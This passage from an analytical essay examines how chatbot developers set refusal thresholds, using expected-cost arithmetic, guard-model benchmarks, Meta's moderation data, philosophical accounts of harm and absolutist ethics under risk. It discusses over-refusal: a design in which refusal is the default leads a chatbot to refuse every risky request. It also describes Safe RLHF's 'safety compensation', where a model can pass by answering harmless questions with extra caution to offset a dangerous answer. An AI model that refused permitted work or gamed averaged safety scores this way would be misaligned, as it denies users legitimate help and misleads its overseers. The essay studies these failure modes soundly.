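Only the losses in the first row are real. The loss of 100 occurs when someone uses the answer to steal a car, so the formula has to multiply it by the chance that this happens. Of 1,000 askers, five are would-be thieves. Answering everyone leads to a loss of 5 × 100 = 500, and refusing everyone leads to a loss of 995 × 1 = 995. The chatbot should therefore answer, and would have to refuse only if a missed harm were more than 199 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

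If we multiply 100 by 0.4, we assume that 400 of the 1,000 askers are thieves because 40% of raters dislike the answer. Using the guard model's score instead would be the same mistake, since most breaches of a written policy about car theft don't lead to a stolen car.

Each number can still have its own threshold. A company that only wants to know whether a request breaks its policy can put 0.7 into the formula, as long as the losses in the formula are those from misapplying the policy. If letting a breach through were twice as bad as refusing a permitted request, the threshold would be 1/3 and the system would refuse. A rule that blocks whatever most raters object to counts votes, and where its threshold should lie depends on how much weight minority views deserve.

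A guard model's score can also help estimate p. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, point out that a classifier may rank items correctly even if its probabilities are wrong. In that case, a developer can try many cut-offs on past examples and keep the one with the lowest total misclassification cost. For misuse, though, the examples would have to record what people did with the answers, which developers seldom find out.

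### Sending close cases to a person

A system can also pass a request to a human reviewer. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to decide. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for the simple case in which either error has a loss of 1 and a deferral has a loss of c. The system defers whenever p, the probability that the request is harmful, lies between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, it defers when p is between 0.2 and 0.8.

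The losses in the car-theft example are unequal, so the band for deferring is lopsided. Answering has an expected loss of 100p, which exceeds the 0.2 loss from deferring once p is above 0.002. Refusing has an expected loss of 1 − p, which exceeds 0.2 as long as p is below 0.8. The system should therefore answer when p is below 0.002, refuse when it is above 0.8 and defer in between. Raising the loss from a missed harm from 1 to 100 moves the lower threshold from 0.2 to 0.002 and doesn't change the upper one.

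The car-theft question, at 0.005, now goes to a reviewer, since the expected loss is 0.2 for deferring and 0.5 for answering. This comparison is right only if the 0.2 covers everything, including any mistakes the reviewer makes. A reviewer who sees only the words of the question can't tell a novelist from a thief any better than the classifier can. If she answers, the expected loss from answering is still 0.5, which brings the total to 0.7. Deferral helps when the reviewer has information that the classifier lacks, such as the user's earlier messages or the meaning of a slang term.

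Chow's rule doesn't need an exact probability for every item. With lines at 0.2 and 0.8, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. In the lopsided case, the system has to distinguish 0.001 from 0.005, which is much harder. ("Can a guard model's score be trusted as a probability?" covers how accurate the scores are.) The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes an alternative that Tortorella proposed in 2000, which sets the lines using the costs and the classifier's measured true and false positive rates.

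Safety regulators in older industries also use two thresholds. Koessler and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where a plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. When a risk falls between two such thresholds, many industries require operators to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

### Drawing a line through severity

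The cost formula can't set a threshold on severity. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that platforms tolerate different content. X permits adult content if the poster labels it, while some Reddit communities want every post to suit a general audience. A guard model that learned one platform's threshold may work badly on another.

FlexBench measures this problem with 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses. Human annotators, starting from a language model's suggestions, put each item in one of five tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. The strict setting counts only benign items as safe, the moderate setting adds the low tier, and the loose setting also adds the moderate tier.

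Ding and colleagues then used a separate set of examples to choose a threshold for existing guard models at each setting. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a classifier misses unsafe items or flags safe ones. Even with the retuned thresholds, Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, scored 83.0 on prompts at the strict setting and 67.1 at the loose one, a fall of 19.2%. They highlight that figure, but WildGuard's score fell further, from 78.8 to 59.2, or about 25%.

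These drops are partly due to how F1 is calculated. F1 tends to fall when unsafe items are rarer, and only a quarter of the items are unsafe at the loose setting, compared with half at the strict one. A classifier that caught 80% of unsafe items and wrongly flagged 20% of safe ones at every setting would have an F1 of 80 at the strict setting and 67 at the loose one, a fall of about 17% with no change in its ability.

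The results for responses are better evidence of a real problem. Qwen3Guard did worst at the strict setting, where unsafe items are most common, so the rarity of unsafe items at looser settings can't explain the gap. Retuning the threshold sometimes failed. WildGuard scored 54.55 on responses at the moderate setting, compared with 77.54 when Ding and colleagues kept its original decisions. A classifier that called every response unsafe would also score 54.55, so the new threshold probably no longer separated safe responses from unsafe ones.

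Ding and colleagues also trained a guard model, FlexGuard, which gives each item a score from 0 to 100. A language model produced the training scores from a written rubric, and the researchers rescaled them to fit existing labels, putting "safe" items between 0 and 40 and "unsafe" ones between 40 and 100. The default cut-offs are 20 for strict, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. With cut-offs tuned to the test, FlexGuard averaged 81.8 on prompts and 80.3 on responses, while the best rivals averaged 77.3 and 77.4. Its lowest score at any setting was 75.8.

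FlexGuard had an advantage on FlexBench because its training scores and the benchmark's suggested labels came from the same rubrics, which the rival guard models had not learned. On public tests with ordinary yes-or-no labels, it averaged 84.0 on prompts, slightly below the 84.4 of an older model, BingoGuard. Training on graded severity probably helps a guard model switch between strict and loose policies, but how much it helps outside FlexBench is uncertain.

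The paper calls FlexGuard's score "calibrated", meaning consistent with the severity labels. A score of 60 doesn't mean that 60 of 100 such items lead to harm. The score is a total of points from a rubric, under which a description of torture got 80 for detailed violent methods and 14 more for features such as how much of the text described them. Comparing the harm of wrongly blocking an item with the harm of wrongly allowing one can't show whether the cut-off should be 40 or 60. The cut-off is a policy choice about how severe content may be before the platform removes it. If the car-theft question scored 35, a strict platform would block it and a moderate one would allow it, even if they agreed on how many askers are thieves.

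### Meta raises its threshold

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in January 2025 that it would raise its thresholds for removing content. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that its filters would need "much higher confidence" before they removed content, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*. The filters would focus on illegal and high-severity violations, and Meta would act on lesser ones only after someone reported the post.

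Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). By the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. Meta raised thresholds, but it also switched off error-prone systems, gave other classifiers more information and added layers of review, so these figures don't isolate the effect of raising thresholds.

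The number of mistakes can fall because a company removes less, and Meta did act on less content in many policy areas. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better measure of accuracy. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives worldwide precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The estimate for December 2024 implies precision of 80% to 90%, so precision seems to have improved much less than the 75% suggests.

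Precision also doesn't account for harmful posts that a platform misses. Meta estimates it by checking a sample of the items it acted on (*Precision*, 2025), so a platform that removed only the most blatant posts could reach almost 100% while leaving most violations up. Meta tracks what remains through prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating posts.

Prevalence hardly changed for most kinds of violation, but violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025. Meta attributed this partly to its work on reducing mistakes, and the prevalence rose again in the second quarter for the same reason. These two increases are the clearest sign that reducing wrong removals led to more missed violations.

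Later figures are harder to interpret. The share had reached 0.19–0.20% by the third quarter, when Meta changed how its reviewers labelled the samples. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), it fell to 0.15–0.16% in the fourth quarter after Meta adjusted its detection technology, then rose to 0.20–0.21% by mid-2026, which Meta attributed to world events. These figures don't show how much of the overall increase came from the higher thresholds.

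Meta doesn't publish the thresholds. If one were 0.9 and the scores were accurate, the company would be treating a wrong removal as nine times as bad as a violation left up. That ratio could be reasonable for a rude comment but reckless for a drug dealer's advertisement, which is a good reason to treat high-severity violations separately.

### Where a single line fails

A threshold turns a tiny difference in score into a complete difference in treatment. With the car-theft costs, the chatbot gives a full answer at p = 0.0098 and none at 0.0100. This matters a great deal to the two users, even though the developer calculates an expected cost of about 0.99 for both actions near the line. A threshold also favours persistent users, because someone who wants to do harm can reword a request until it scores lower, while an honest user may give up. Partial answers would make the change less abrupt,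 and "What does minimising expected harm add?" covers how to choose among several responses.

One line also fits badly when harms differ in size. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment of x dollars. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one brings a benefit of $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of x, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of x. Setting the two expected values equal gives a threshold for refusal of

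(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

For a payment of $100 the threshold is about 0.15, and for $10,000 it is about 0.02. If the bank used 0.15 for every payment, it would approve a $10,000 payment with a 10% chance of fraud, at an expected loss of $820, when refusing would have cost $16. A chatbot developer can set a separate threshold for each category of harm, which helps, but a category such as "illicit" can include both shoplifting and armed robbery.

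The right line also depends on how common harm is among the requests that the system screens. Imagine a filter that, at its current threshold, catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 5% of harmless ones. A missed harm again costs 100 and a wrong refusal 1. The table compares two services that each receive 100,000 requests:

| | 1 request in 200 is harmful | 1 request in 2,000 is harmful |
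|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 450 | 45 |
| Harmful requests answered | 50 | 5 |
| Harmless requests refused | 4,975 | 4,998 |
| Total cost with the filter | 9,975 | 5,498 |
| Total cost of answering everything | 50,000 | 5,000 |

On the first service, about 92% of refusals are mistakes, yet the filter reduces the total damage by four-fifths. On the second, the same filter does more damage than it prevents. The second service's developer should raise the threshold so that the filter refuses fewer harmless requests, or remove the filter.

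Elkan proved how to correct a probability when the overall share of harmful items changes from b to b′. In terms of odds, his result is

p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Suppose a classifier is trained on data in which half the requests are harmful, and it gives a new request a 0.7 probability of being harmful. On a service where one request in 200 is harmful, the probability corrected for that lower rate is about 0.012. On a forum where one in 20 is harmful, it is about 0.11. The correction assumes that harmful requests in both places look like the harmful ones in the training data, and that harmless requests look like the harmless ones. If thieves on the forum use slang that was missing from the training data, the developer will need new training examples as well as a new threshold.

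## What does minimising expected harm add?

The expected-harm rule can be used to compare any number of actions, while a rule that only chooses between answering in full and refusing excludes partial answers. For example, a car owner who asks how thieves get into cars might be satisfied with an answer that names the common methods without explaining how to carry them out. The expected-harm rule also allows the size of the harm to vary between requests.

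### The rule with three actions

For each action it could take, the system adds the cost of any help it would withhold to the expected harm, and chooses the action with the lowest total:

expected loss = sum of (probability × severity) + cost of withheld help

In the car-theft example, 5 of every 1,000 askers are would-be thieves and 995 are honest. Suppose the chatbot can give a detailed answer, give a general overview or refuse, with these invented losses:

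| Action | Harm if the asker is a would-be thief | Loss if the asker is honest | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| General overview | 10 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The overview's total, for instance, is 0.005 × 10 + 0.995 × 0.3, or about 0.35. The overview is the best choice because it removes 90% of the harm that thieves would do and only 30% of the value to honest askers. If honest askers lost more than about 45% of that value, the detailed answer would be better.

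Now suppose the question concerns something more dangerous than car theft, with harms 100 times as large but the same share of ill-intentioned askers. The expected loss is then 50 for the detailed answer, about 5.3 for the overview and still 1.00 for refusal, so the chatbot should refuse. A chatbot that used a fixed threshold on the probability of misuse would treat the two requests alike, since that probability is 0.005 in both.

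The threshold from the previous section is the special case of minimising expected harm with two actions and fixed harm values. Without the overview as an option, the rule gives the same cut-off as before, a probability of misuse (p) of about 0.0099. With the overview and the original harm values, the chatbot should give the detailed answer when p is below about 0.0033, give the overview when p is between about 0.0033 and about 0.065, and refuse when p is higher.

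The middle option also softens the jump from answering fully to refusing at a single threshold. At p = 0.0099, answering fully and refusing both have an expected loss of about 0.99, compared with 0.40 for the overview. OpenAI trains its models to give such partial answers ("How do graded responses work in deployed systems?").

### What counts as harm

To fill in the table's harm column, a developer needs a definition of harm, and philosophers disagree about the definition. The most widely held one is the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off had nobody performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. They compare what happened with what would have happened under a chosen default action:

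harm = expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

U, the person's utility, is a number measuring how well off she is. The formula counts only the cases in which the default would have been better for her. Cases in which it would have been worse are benefits.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

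| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Would have died untreated, but survive | 30% | 40% |
| Would have survived untreated, but die | 0% | 10% |

A rule that counts only deaths ranks the treatments equally. Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically favour Treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived. To capture that preference, they take an action's expected utility and subtract its expected harm multiplied by a number they call harm aversion. Treatment 1 then scores higher whenever harm aversion is above zero.

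Survival rates alone can't establish the 10% in the table, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. The figure depends on assuming that Treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered without it and patients who would not. Without that assumption, the same survival rates would fit any share from 0% to 20%. Measuring harm in this sense therefore requires a causal model as well as outcome data.

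The distinction can affect real decisions. Richens and colleagues applied their method to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. In the model, a dose somewhat below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

The counterfactual account has trouble with cases in which a second cause would have had the same effect if the first had not occurred. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. The account in its simplest form implies that the heart attack did him no harm, because he would have died anyway.

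Their rival definition has two main conditions. The event must have caused the outcome instead of a better one, and the outcome must fall below a default utility, a baseline level of well-being. Their test for causation lets us hold some facts fixed as they actually were. If we hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill Batman, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

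The default utility separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters expect tips and depend on them, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

Each side has counterexamples to the other's definition. Richens and colleagues handle cases like Batman's by counting only the effects that follow selected causal paths, but Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the analyst too much freedom to tailor the result. In reply, Richens and colleagues describe an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had attempted a rescue, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't. The definition from Beckers and colleagues implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though the officer couldn't have saved him.

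The two definitions also give different figures for the treatments. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%. The 16% matches the share of patients who die after Treatment 1 but would have been cured by Treatment 2 (80% of the 20% who die). The 20% includes everyone Treatment 2 kills, even those the disease would have killed anyway.

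The definitions also give different results for the thief in the previous section, who would do 100 units of damage with the chatbot's answer and 80 without it. The counterfactual account attributes 20 units to the answer, which is the right number for choosing an action, while the causal account can attribute all 100. The causal account seems better suited to assigning blame afterwards. Under the counterfactual account, ten companies could each put their own harm near zero by reasoning that the other nine chatbots would answer anyway, even though the thief can get his answer from any of them.

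### Why the default matters

Suppose a developer ignores benefits, applies the counterfactual definition to everyone affected, and looks for the action that does the least harm. The result depends entirely on the default:

| Action | Harm if the default is refusal | Harm if the default is a detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 0.50 | 0 |
| General overview | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1.00 |

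A chatbot that minimises expected harm would always choose the default, the action against which harm is measured, because an action compared with itself does no harm. If the default is refusal, honest askers who get no answer have only missed a benefit, so the chatbot would refuse every request that carries any risk. If the default is a detailed answer, withholding it harms those askers, so the chatbot would always answer in full.

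The expected-harm rule avoids this by also counting what people lose when help is withheld. Richens and colleagues proved that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus the default's. So if harm and benefit have equal weight, changing the default changes every action's score by the same amount and does not affect their ranking.

The default matters again once a developer gives harm extra weight. If the default is refusal, refusal ranks above the overview when a unit of harm counts for more than about 14 units of benefit. The threshold is only about 1.5 units for a detailed answer to rank above the overview when the detailed answer is the default.

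Neither group of researchers offers a general method for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues say that a doctor who doesn't give the standard treatment harms the patient, while a passer-by with no duty of care merely fails to help. By analogy, a company has a weaker case for treating refusal as harmless if it sells its chatbot as a medical assistant than if the chatbot books restaurant tables.

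### A system that lists consequences

Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*, built a moderation system that tries to write out the harms and benefits of answering a request. (Jing-Jing Li also led the *PLURIHARMS* study.) A language model first lists the people and groups an answer could affect, then the actions that could harm or benefit each of them, and then the effects of each action. It labels every effect in three ways:

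- **Likelihood:** low (under 30%), medium (30% to 70%) or high (over 70%).
- **Severity:** minor, significant, substantial or major.
- **Timing:** immediate or later.

A separate formula converts the labels into weights, multiplies the weights for each effect, and adds up the results, counting benefits as negative. The system classifies a request as unsafe if the total is above zero. The formula has 28 adjustable weights, including 16 for types of harmful action such as fraud or self-harm, and anybody can inspect them.

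For "Can you explain how phishing scams work?", the largest harm contributed 0.21 and each of the three largest benefits contributed −0.13. All the effects summed to −0.05, so the system narrowly classified the request as safe. A bank that wanted a stricter system could raise the weight on fraud, which might push the total above zero.

To make the system affordable, Li and colleagues had five large models analyse about 19,000 prompts, then trained two small models to imitate the large ones, one for harms and one for benefits. They fitted the 28 weights to 500 prompts already labelled "harmful" or "benign".

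SafetyAnalyst scored an average F1 of 81.2 on public tests, compared with 71.7 for WildGuard, the best of the other moderation systems, and 81.6 for GPT-4, a general-purpose model. Nearly all of its lead over WildGuard comes from one benchmark, SORRY-Bench, which supplied 55% of the prompts. WildGuard did better on four of the six test sets. About 90% of the prompts came from test sets with no safe prompts, where a system that called everything unsafe would score 100. The average is therefore weak evidence of how often SafetyAnalyst would refuse legitimate requests.

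The fitted weights also depart from the expected-harm rule. Harms with a likelihood under 30% got a weight near zero, and every severity level above "minor" got the same weight. When Li and colleagues randomly shuffled the severity labels, the F1 score on ordinary prompts from WildGuardTest fell only from 90.9 to 90.7, while shuffling the likelihood labels reduced it to 82.0. A benefit counted only 7.6% as much as a comparable harm.

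With these weights, a 0.5% chance of car theft and a 0.5% chance of mass poisoning would both count for almost nothing. The cause probably lies in the labels rather than the method. The researchers chose the weights that best predicted yes-or-no labels, which don't record how bad a harm would be. Li and colleagues suggest that the labels also understated the benefits of helping. A developer could set the weights by hand, but would then have to justify them without test scores as evidence.

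Listing consequences is also slow and sometimes incomplete. SafetyAnalyst took about 6 seconds per prompt on one graphics processor, compared with 0.2 seconds for WildGuard. When a test prompt asked for a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies, SafetyAnalyst failed to list the physical harm to the babies.

### When safe answers offset dangerous ones

A developer can also build expected harm into a chatbot's training. The best-known early method is Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues published in 2023. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people prefer. Safe RLHF scores answers separately for helpfulness and harmfulness. Training maximises the average helpfulness score while keeping the average harmfulness score at or below a limit.

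Dai and colleagues began by requiring every answer to stay within the limit, but that is hard to train for, so they limited the average instead. Harmless answers have negative cost scores, so they can offset a dangerous one. Suppose the limit is zero, nine answers score −1 and one dangerous answer scores +8. The average is −0.1, so the model passes. A model could even pass by giving more cautious answers to harmless questions, because their lower scores would offset the dangerous answer's score.

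In 2024, Peng and colleagues named this problem "safety compensation" and proposed Rectified Policy Optimization, which penalises violations prompt by prompt so that a very safe answer to one prompt cannot offset a harmful answer to another. In the example, the nine harmless answers would count as 0 instead of −1, and the average cost would rise to 0.8, above the limit.

Removing the negative scores isn't enough if the limit on the average is above zero. With an allowed average of 0.1, a model could give one answer with a harm score of 10 for every 99 harmless ones. A developer who worries about the worst answers would need to limit those directly, for example by capping the average score of the worst 1%. But a stricter limit on single answers makes each mistake by the scoring model matter more, because low scores on other answers can no longer offset a wrongly high score on a harmless one.

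### Deciding how to release a model

Companies can apply the same arithmetic to a much larger choice, namely who gets access to a new model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the yearly harm from each type of cyberattack as

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The calculation estimates how much harm AI adds for each type of attack, sums the results, and adjusts the total for how widely the company releases the model. For phishing, it starts with 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, which comes to $80 billion a year without AI. It then assumes that a capable model adds 16 million attempts with a 12% success rate, for another $19.2 billion.

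Their example is a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 trials. The estimates for different kinds of release are:

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with the model free to download | $135.8 billion |
| Any customer, over the internet | $67.9 billion |
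| Any customer, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Company staff only | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with a reference figure of $1 billion from a California law. They treat the figure as a rough guide because the law refers to damage from a single incident, whereas their totals cover a year of mostly small crimes.

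The researchers estimated nearly all the inputs themselves, and they make a strong claim only about open access over the internet. Their estimate for open access stays above $1 billion even if worldwide cybercrime costs $100 billion a year instead of the $500 billion they assume. Their estimate for vetted customers depends on unsourced guesses about how well vetting keeps criminals out. They give no number for biological weapons because sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that there is no record to check an estimate against.

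Unlike the car-theft table, this calculation doesn't count withheld help. It also sets the value of AI for cyber defence to zero, as the researchers acknowledge. Keeping the model inside the company therefore always has the lowest total, as refusal did when it was the default and benefits didn't count. The calculation can show whether a release exceeds a chosen limit, but not which release is best.

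Subtracting the harm that would happen anyway also brings back the problem of the ten chatbots. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI's safety framework uses "marginal risk" to account for other companies' behaviour. If every rival has already released a similar model, each new release seems to add little risk.

### Are the totals worth trusting?

One fair criticism is that the severity numbers are guesses. Nobody measured the 100 in the car-theft example, and software's estimates are no better. Crowdworkers who checked SafetyAnalyst's lists found 54% of the harmful effects plausible and 70% of the severity labels reasonable.

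However, a poor estimate of harm can still lead to the right decision. If the overview always does a tenth as much harm as the detailed answer, it remains the best choice as long as the detailed answer's harm is between about 66 and about 1,390. A developer who is sure only that this harm is between 100 and 1,000 can therefore still choose the overview. If the plausible range crosses one of those limits, the developer knows which estimate to improve. This defence is weakest when a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous harm ("Can the gravest harms be ruled out when they are only possible?").

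Any threshold implies a guess about how bad one kind of error is compared with the other, even if nobody states the numbers. Writing them down lets outsiders check them. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) argue in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that observers can't infer from an AI system's behaviour alone how much harm it expects its actions to do. They describe a medical AI that has learned the exact effects of two treatments. Two internal models would fit everything it has done so far, but would lead it to recommend opposite treatments for patients whose blood pressure another drug has changed.

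Another complaint is that a total hides who bears the harm. Over 1,000 car-theft questions, detailed answers cause a loss of 500, all to car owners. Overviews cause a loss of about 350, of which 50 falls on car owners and the rest on the people who asked. Someone could reasonably care more about harm to car owners, who never chose the risk.

Beckers and colleagues give a similar example, in which two policies each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. The total harm is equal, but most people would judge the policies differently if one harmed people at random and the other harmed only poor African Americans. People also object to placing all of a risk on one known person, even if the expected harm is no greater than when everyone shares it.

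One response, which Beckers and colleagues discuss, is to adjust each person's probability of harm before adding. This works only if the adjustment fits the case. A policy that certainly harms one person has an expected harm of 1, and so does a policy that gives each of 1,000 people a 1-in-1,000 chance of the same harm. An adjustment that triples small probabilities raises the second policy's total to 3, making it look worse than the first, while one that treats small probabilities as zero reduces that total to 0. Beckers and colleagues note that people sometimes exaggerate small risks and sometimes ignore them, so how people respond to risk doesn't determine which adjustment to use.

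A simpler remedy is to report each group's losses alongside the total and to limit how much any one group may lose. SafetyAnalyst already lists the people affected, but none of its 28 weights depends on who they are.

The hardest problem is that some harms have no agreed unit. Insurers can price a stolen car, but humiliation and loss of privacy have no market price. Even with a common scale, adding harms assumes that one unit means the same for everyone. Li and colleagues concede that adding up harms and benefits won't be enough for safe decisions, partly because people may have no way to compare some values.

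People seem to rate harm on different scales. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li and colleagues found that raters who leaned towards authority and power over universal concern for others gave more weight to sexual content and less to harm to children. The effects were small, but a developer can't correct them by rescaling each person's answers, because they concern the relative weight of different harms.

The practical reply is to run the calculation with several people's weights. Suppose three people agree on everything in the car-theft example except how bad a theft is. They put the detailed answer's harm at 100, 1,000 and 2,000, and the overview's at a tenth as much. The first two should choose the overview, and the third should choose refusal. The tenfold difference between the first two doesn't affect the decision, but the third person's higher figure does, and more arithmetic can't settle whose weights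 to use (see "Whose judgment should decide when people disagree?").

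## Can the gravest harms be ruled out when they are only possible?

People who disagree about how bad a mass poisoning would be may still agree that a chatbot must never help with one. Developers can apply an absolute ban without estimating how severe the harm would be, and honest users' convenience can't outweigh it. But the ban settles only what to do when an answer would certainly help a poisoner, and for most requests a developer knows only that the answer might.

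### Applying a ban to a risk

Jackson and Smith (2006) raised this problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* for absolutist ethical theories, which forbid certain kinds of act whatever the benefits. In their main example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. We can save them only by shooting him, and we don't know whether he is doing it on purpose. If he isn't, we may be intentionally killing an innocent person, which an absolutist forbids.

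*Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018), a thesis that defends absolutist theories, uses medical examples to set out three rules for acts that might break an absolute ban. The first forbids any act with some chance of breaking the ban, which would rule out nearly everything, since almost any act could harm somebody. The second forbids only acts that are certain to break the ban, so it would permit nearly everything. The third forbids an act when its chance of breaking the ban exceeds some limit.

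Jackson and Smith argued that setting a limit on the acceptable chance of harm leads to contradictions. Suppose a doctor must never harm a patient, and this rules out any action with more than a 5% chance of doing so. Two patients each urgently need a drug that has a 4% chance of harming them (these figures are invented). Each treatment is within the limit, so the doctor ought to give it. But the chance of harming at least one of the two is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the doctor ought not to treat both.

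### Replies to the two-patient problem

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that such bans protect individuals, so the risk to each person is what matters. Each patient faces a 4% risk, and the pair has no separate right against harm, so the doctor may treat both. Lee-Stronach objects that the contradiction returns when all the risks fall on one person. If one patient needs three drugs with a 4% risk each, every drug is within the limit, but the whole course carries a risk of 11.5%. Whether the doctor may prescribe all three then depends on whether the course counts as one act or three. The reply also has the uncomfortable consequence that an act exposing ten million strangers to a one-in-a-million risk of death each would stay within everyone's limit, although we should expect it to kill ten of them.

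In *Moral Absolutism Defended*, Hawley (2008) proposed that the doctor first eliminate every option whose risk exceeds the limit, then choose the best of the rest. Treating both patients exceeds the limit, so the doctor treats one. Lee-Stronach answers with a case of thirty patients, each 90% likely to respond to Drug A and 10% likely to respond to Drug B. The wrong drug harms a patient, and the limit is now a 95% risk of harming anyone. Giving everyone Drug A has a 96% chance of harming at least one patient, and giving any of them Drug B instead is riskier. Hawley's rule therefore eliminates every way of treating all thirty, although Drug A is clearly the best choice for each of them. It would let the doctor give Drug A to 28 patients and turn two away, because the risk would then be 94.8%.

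Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, answer the critics with ordinary expected utility theory. They defend the view that saving a life matters more than preventing any number of mild headaches. To express this without infinite numbers, they let each further headache count for less than the one before. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives a simple example in which the first headache counts 1, the second ½, the third ¼, and so on. The total never reaches 2, so a death that counts 2 is worse than any number of headaches.

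Because every value is finite, the theory can compare a small risk of death with a headache. But those numbers would be a bad choice, since a 40% risk of death would count 0.8, less than a single headache. Suppose a death counts 2,000 instead. A 0.1% risk of death then counts 2, which is the upper limit for headaches, so no number of headaches can outweigh it, while enough headaches can outweigh a smaller risk. In effect, someone still has to choose a probability threshold, which equals the headaches' upper limit divided by the value of a death.

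Martin Smith objects that this approach places different values on different people's wellbeing. The millionth person's headache counts for almost nothing, only because so many others have headaches too. Lee-Stronach himself raises another difficulty. A donor can cure 10,000 headaches, worth about 5 units, or take a 1% chance of saving a life worth 10 units, which has an expected value of 0.1. She cures the headaches, then receives the same sum again. If her first gift counts when valuing the second, curing more headaches is worth only about 0.001 and she should try to save the life. If it doesn't count, she should cure headaches again. Lee-Stronach suggests judging the gifts together when the same people's claims still compete for her help, but he calls this only a sketch.

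### How small risks add up

A chatbot developer has to decide how many answers to judge together. If each answer has a chance p of causing a grave harm and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one harm over n answers is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a risk of 1 in 10,000 per answer, this gives:

| Answers | Chance of at least one harm | Expected number of harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
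| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 1 |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 5 |

The middle column assumes that each answer causes harm independently of the others. Suppose all 10,000 answers share one hidden flaw, so that either all of them cause harm or none does. The chance of any harm is then 0.01%, but if it happens there are 10,000 harms at once. The expected number is still 1, so the two situations are equally bad under the ordinary expected-harm rule ("What does minimising expected harm add?"), but someone who mainly wants to prevent a single enormous disaster might judge them differently.

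If a system gives n answers, each with a probability of at most p of causing a grave harm, the chance of at least one such harm can't exceed n × p, whether or not the risks are independent. A developer who wants to keep that chance at or below 1% over a million answers can therefore cap the risk of each answer at 1 in 100 million. But the cap is useful only if the system can distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 million from a risk of 1 in a million.

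Some philosophers think we may ignore risks below a certain size, such as the risk of a fatal crash when we drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend. Martin Smith tests this idea with a pile of 10 million identical pills, one of them poisoned and the rest painkillers. If we may ignore risks below 1 in 5 million, we may give a friend a pill from the pile. But if 10 million people were each given one, each handover would be permissible by the same rule, and one person would certainly be poisoned. A company whose chatbot answers millions of questions is more like someone who hands out the whole pile than someone who gives a friend one pill.

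Smith himself proposes deciding which risks are negligible by how abnormal an outcome would be, instead of how improbable it is. A fatal crash on a short drive would be abnormal because we would look for an explanation, while picking the poisoned pill would need no more explanation than picking any other. This fits many people's intuitions about the two cases, but a developer would need a way to measure abnormality.

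### Consulting the theory that predicts the most harm

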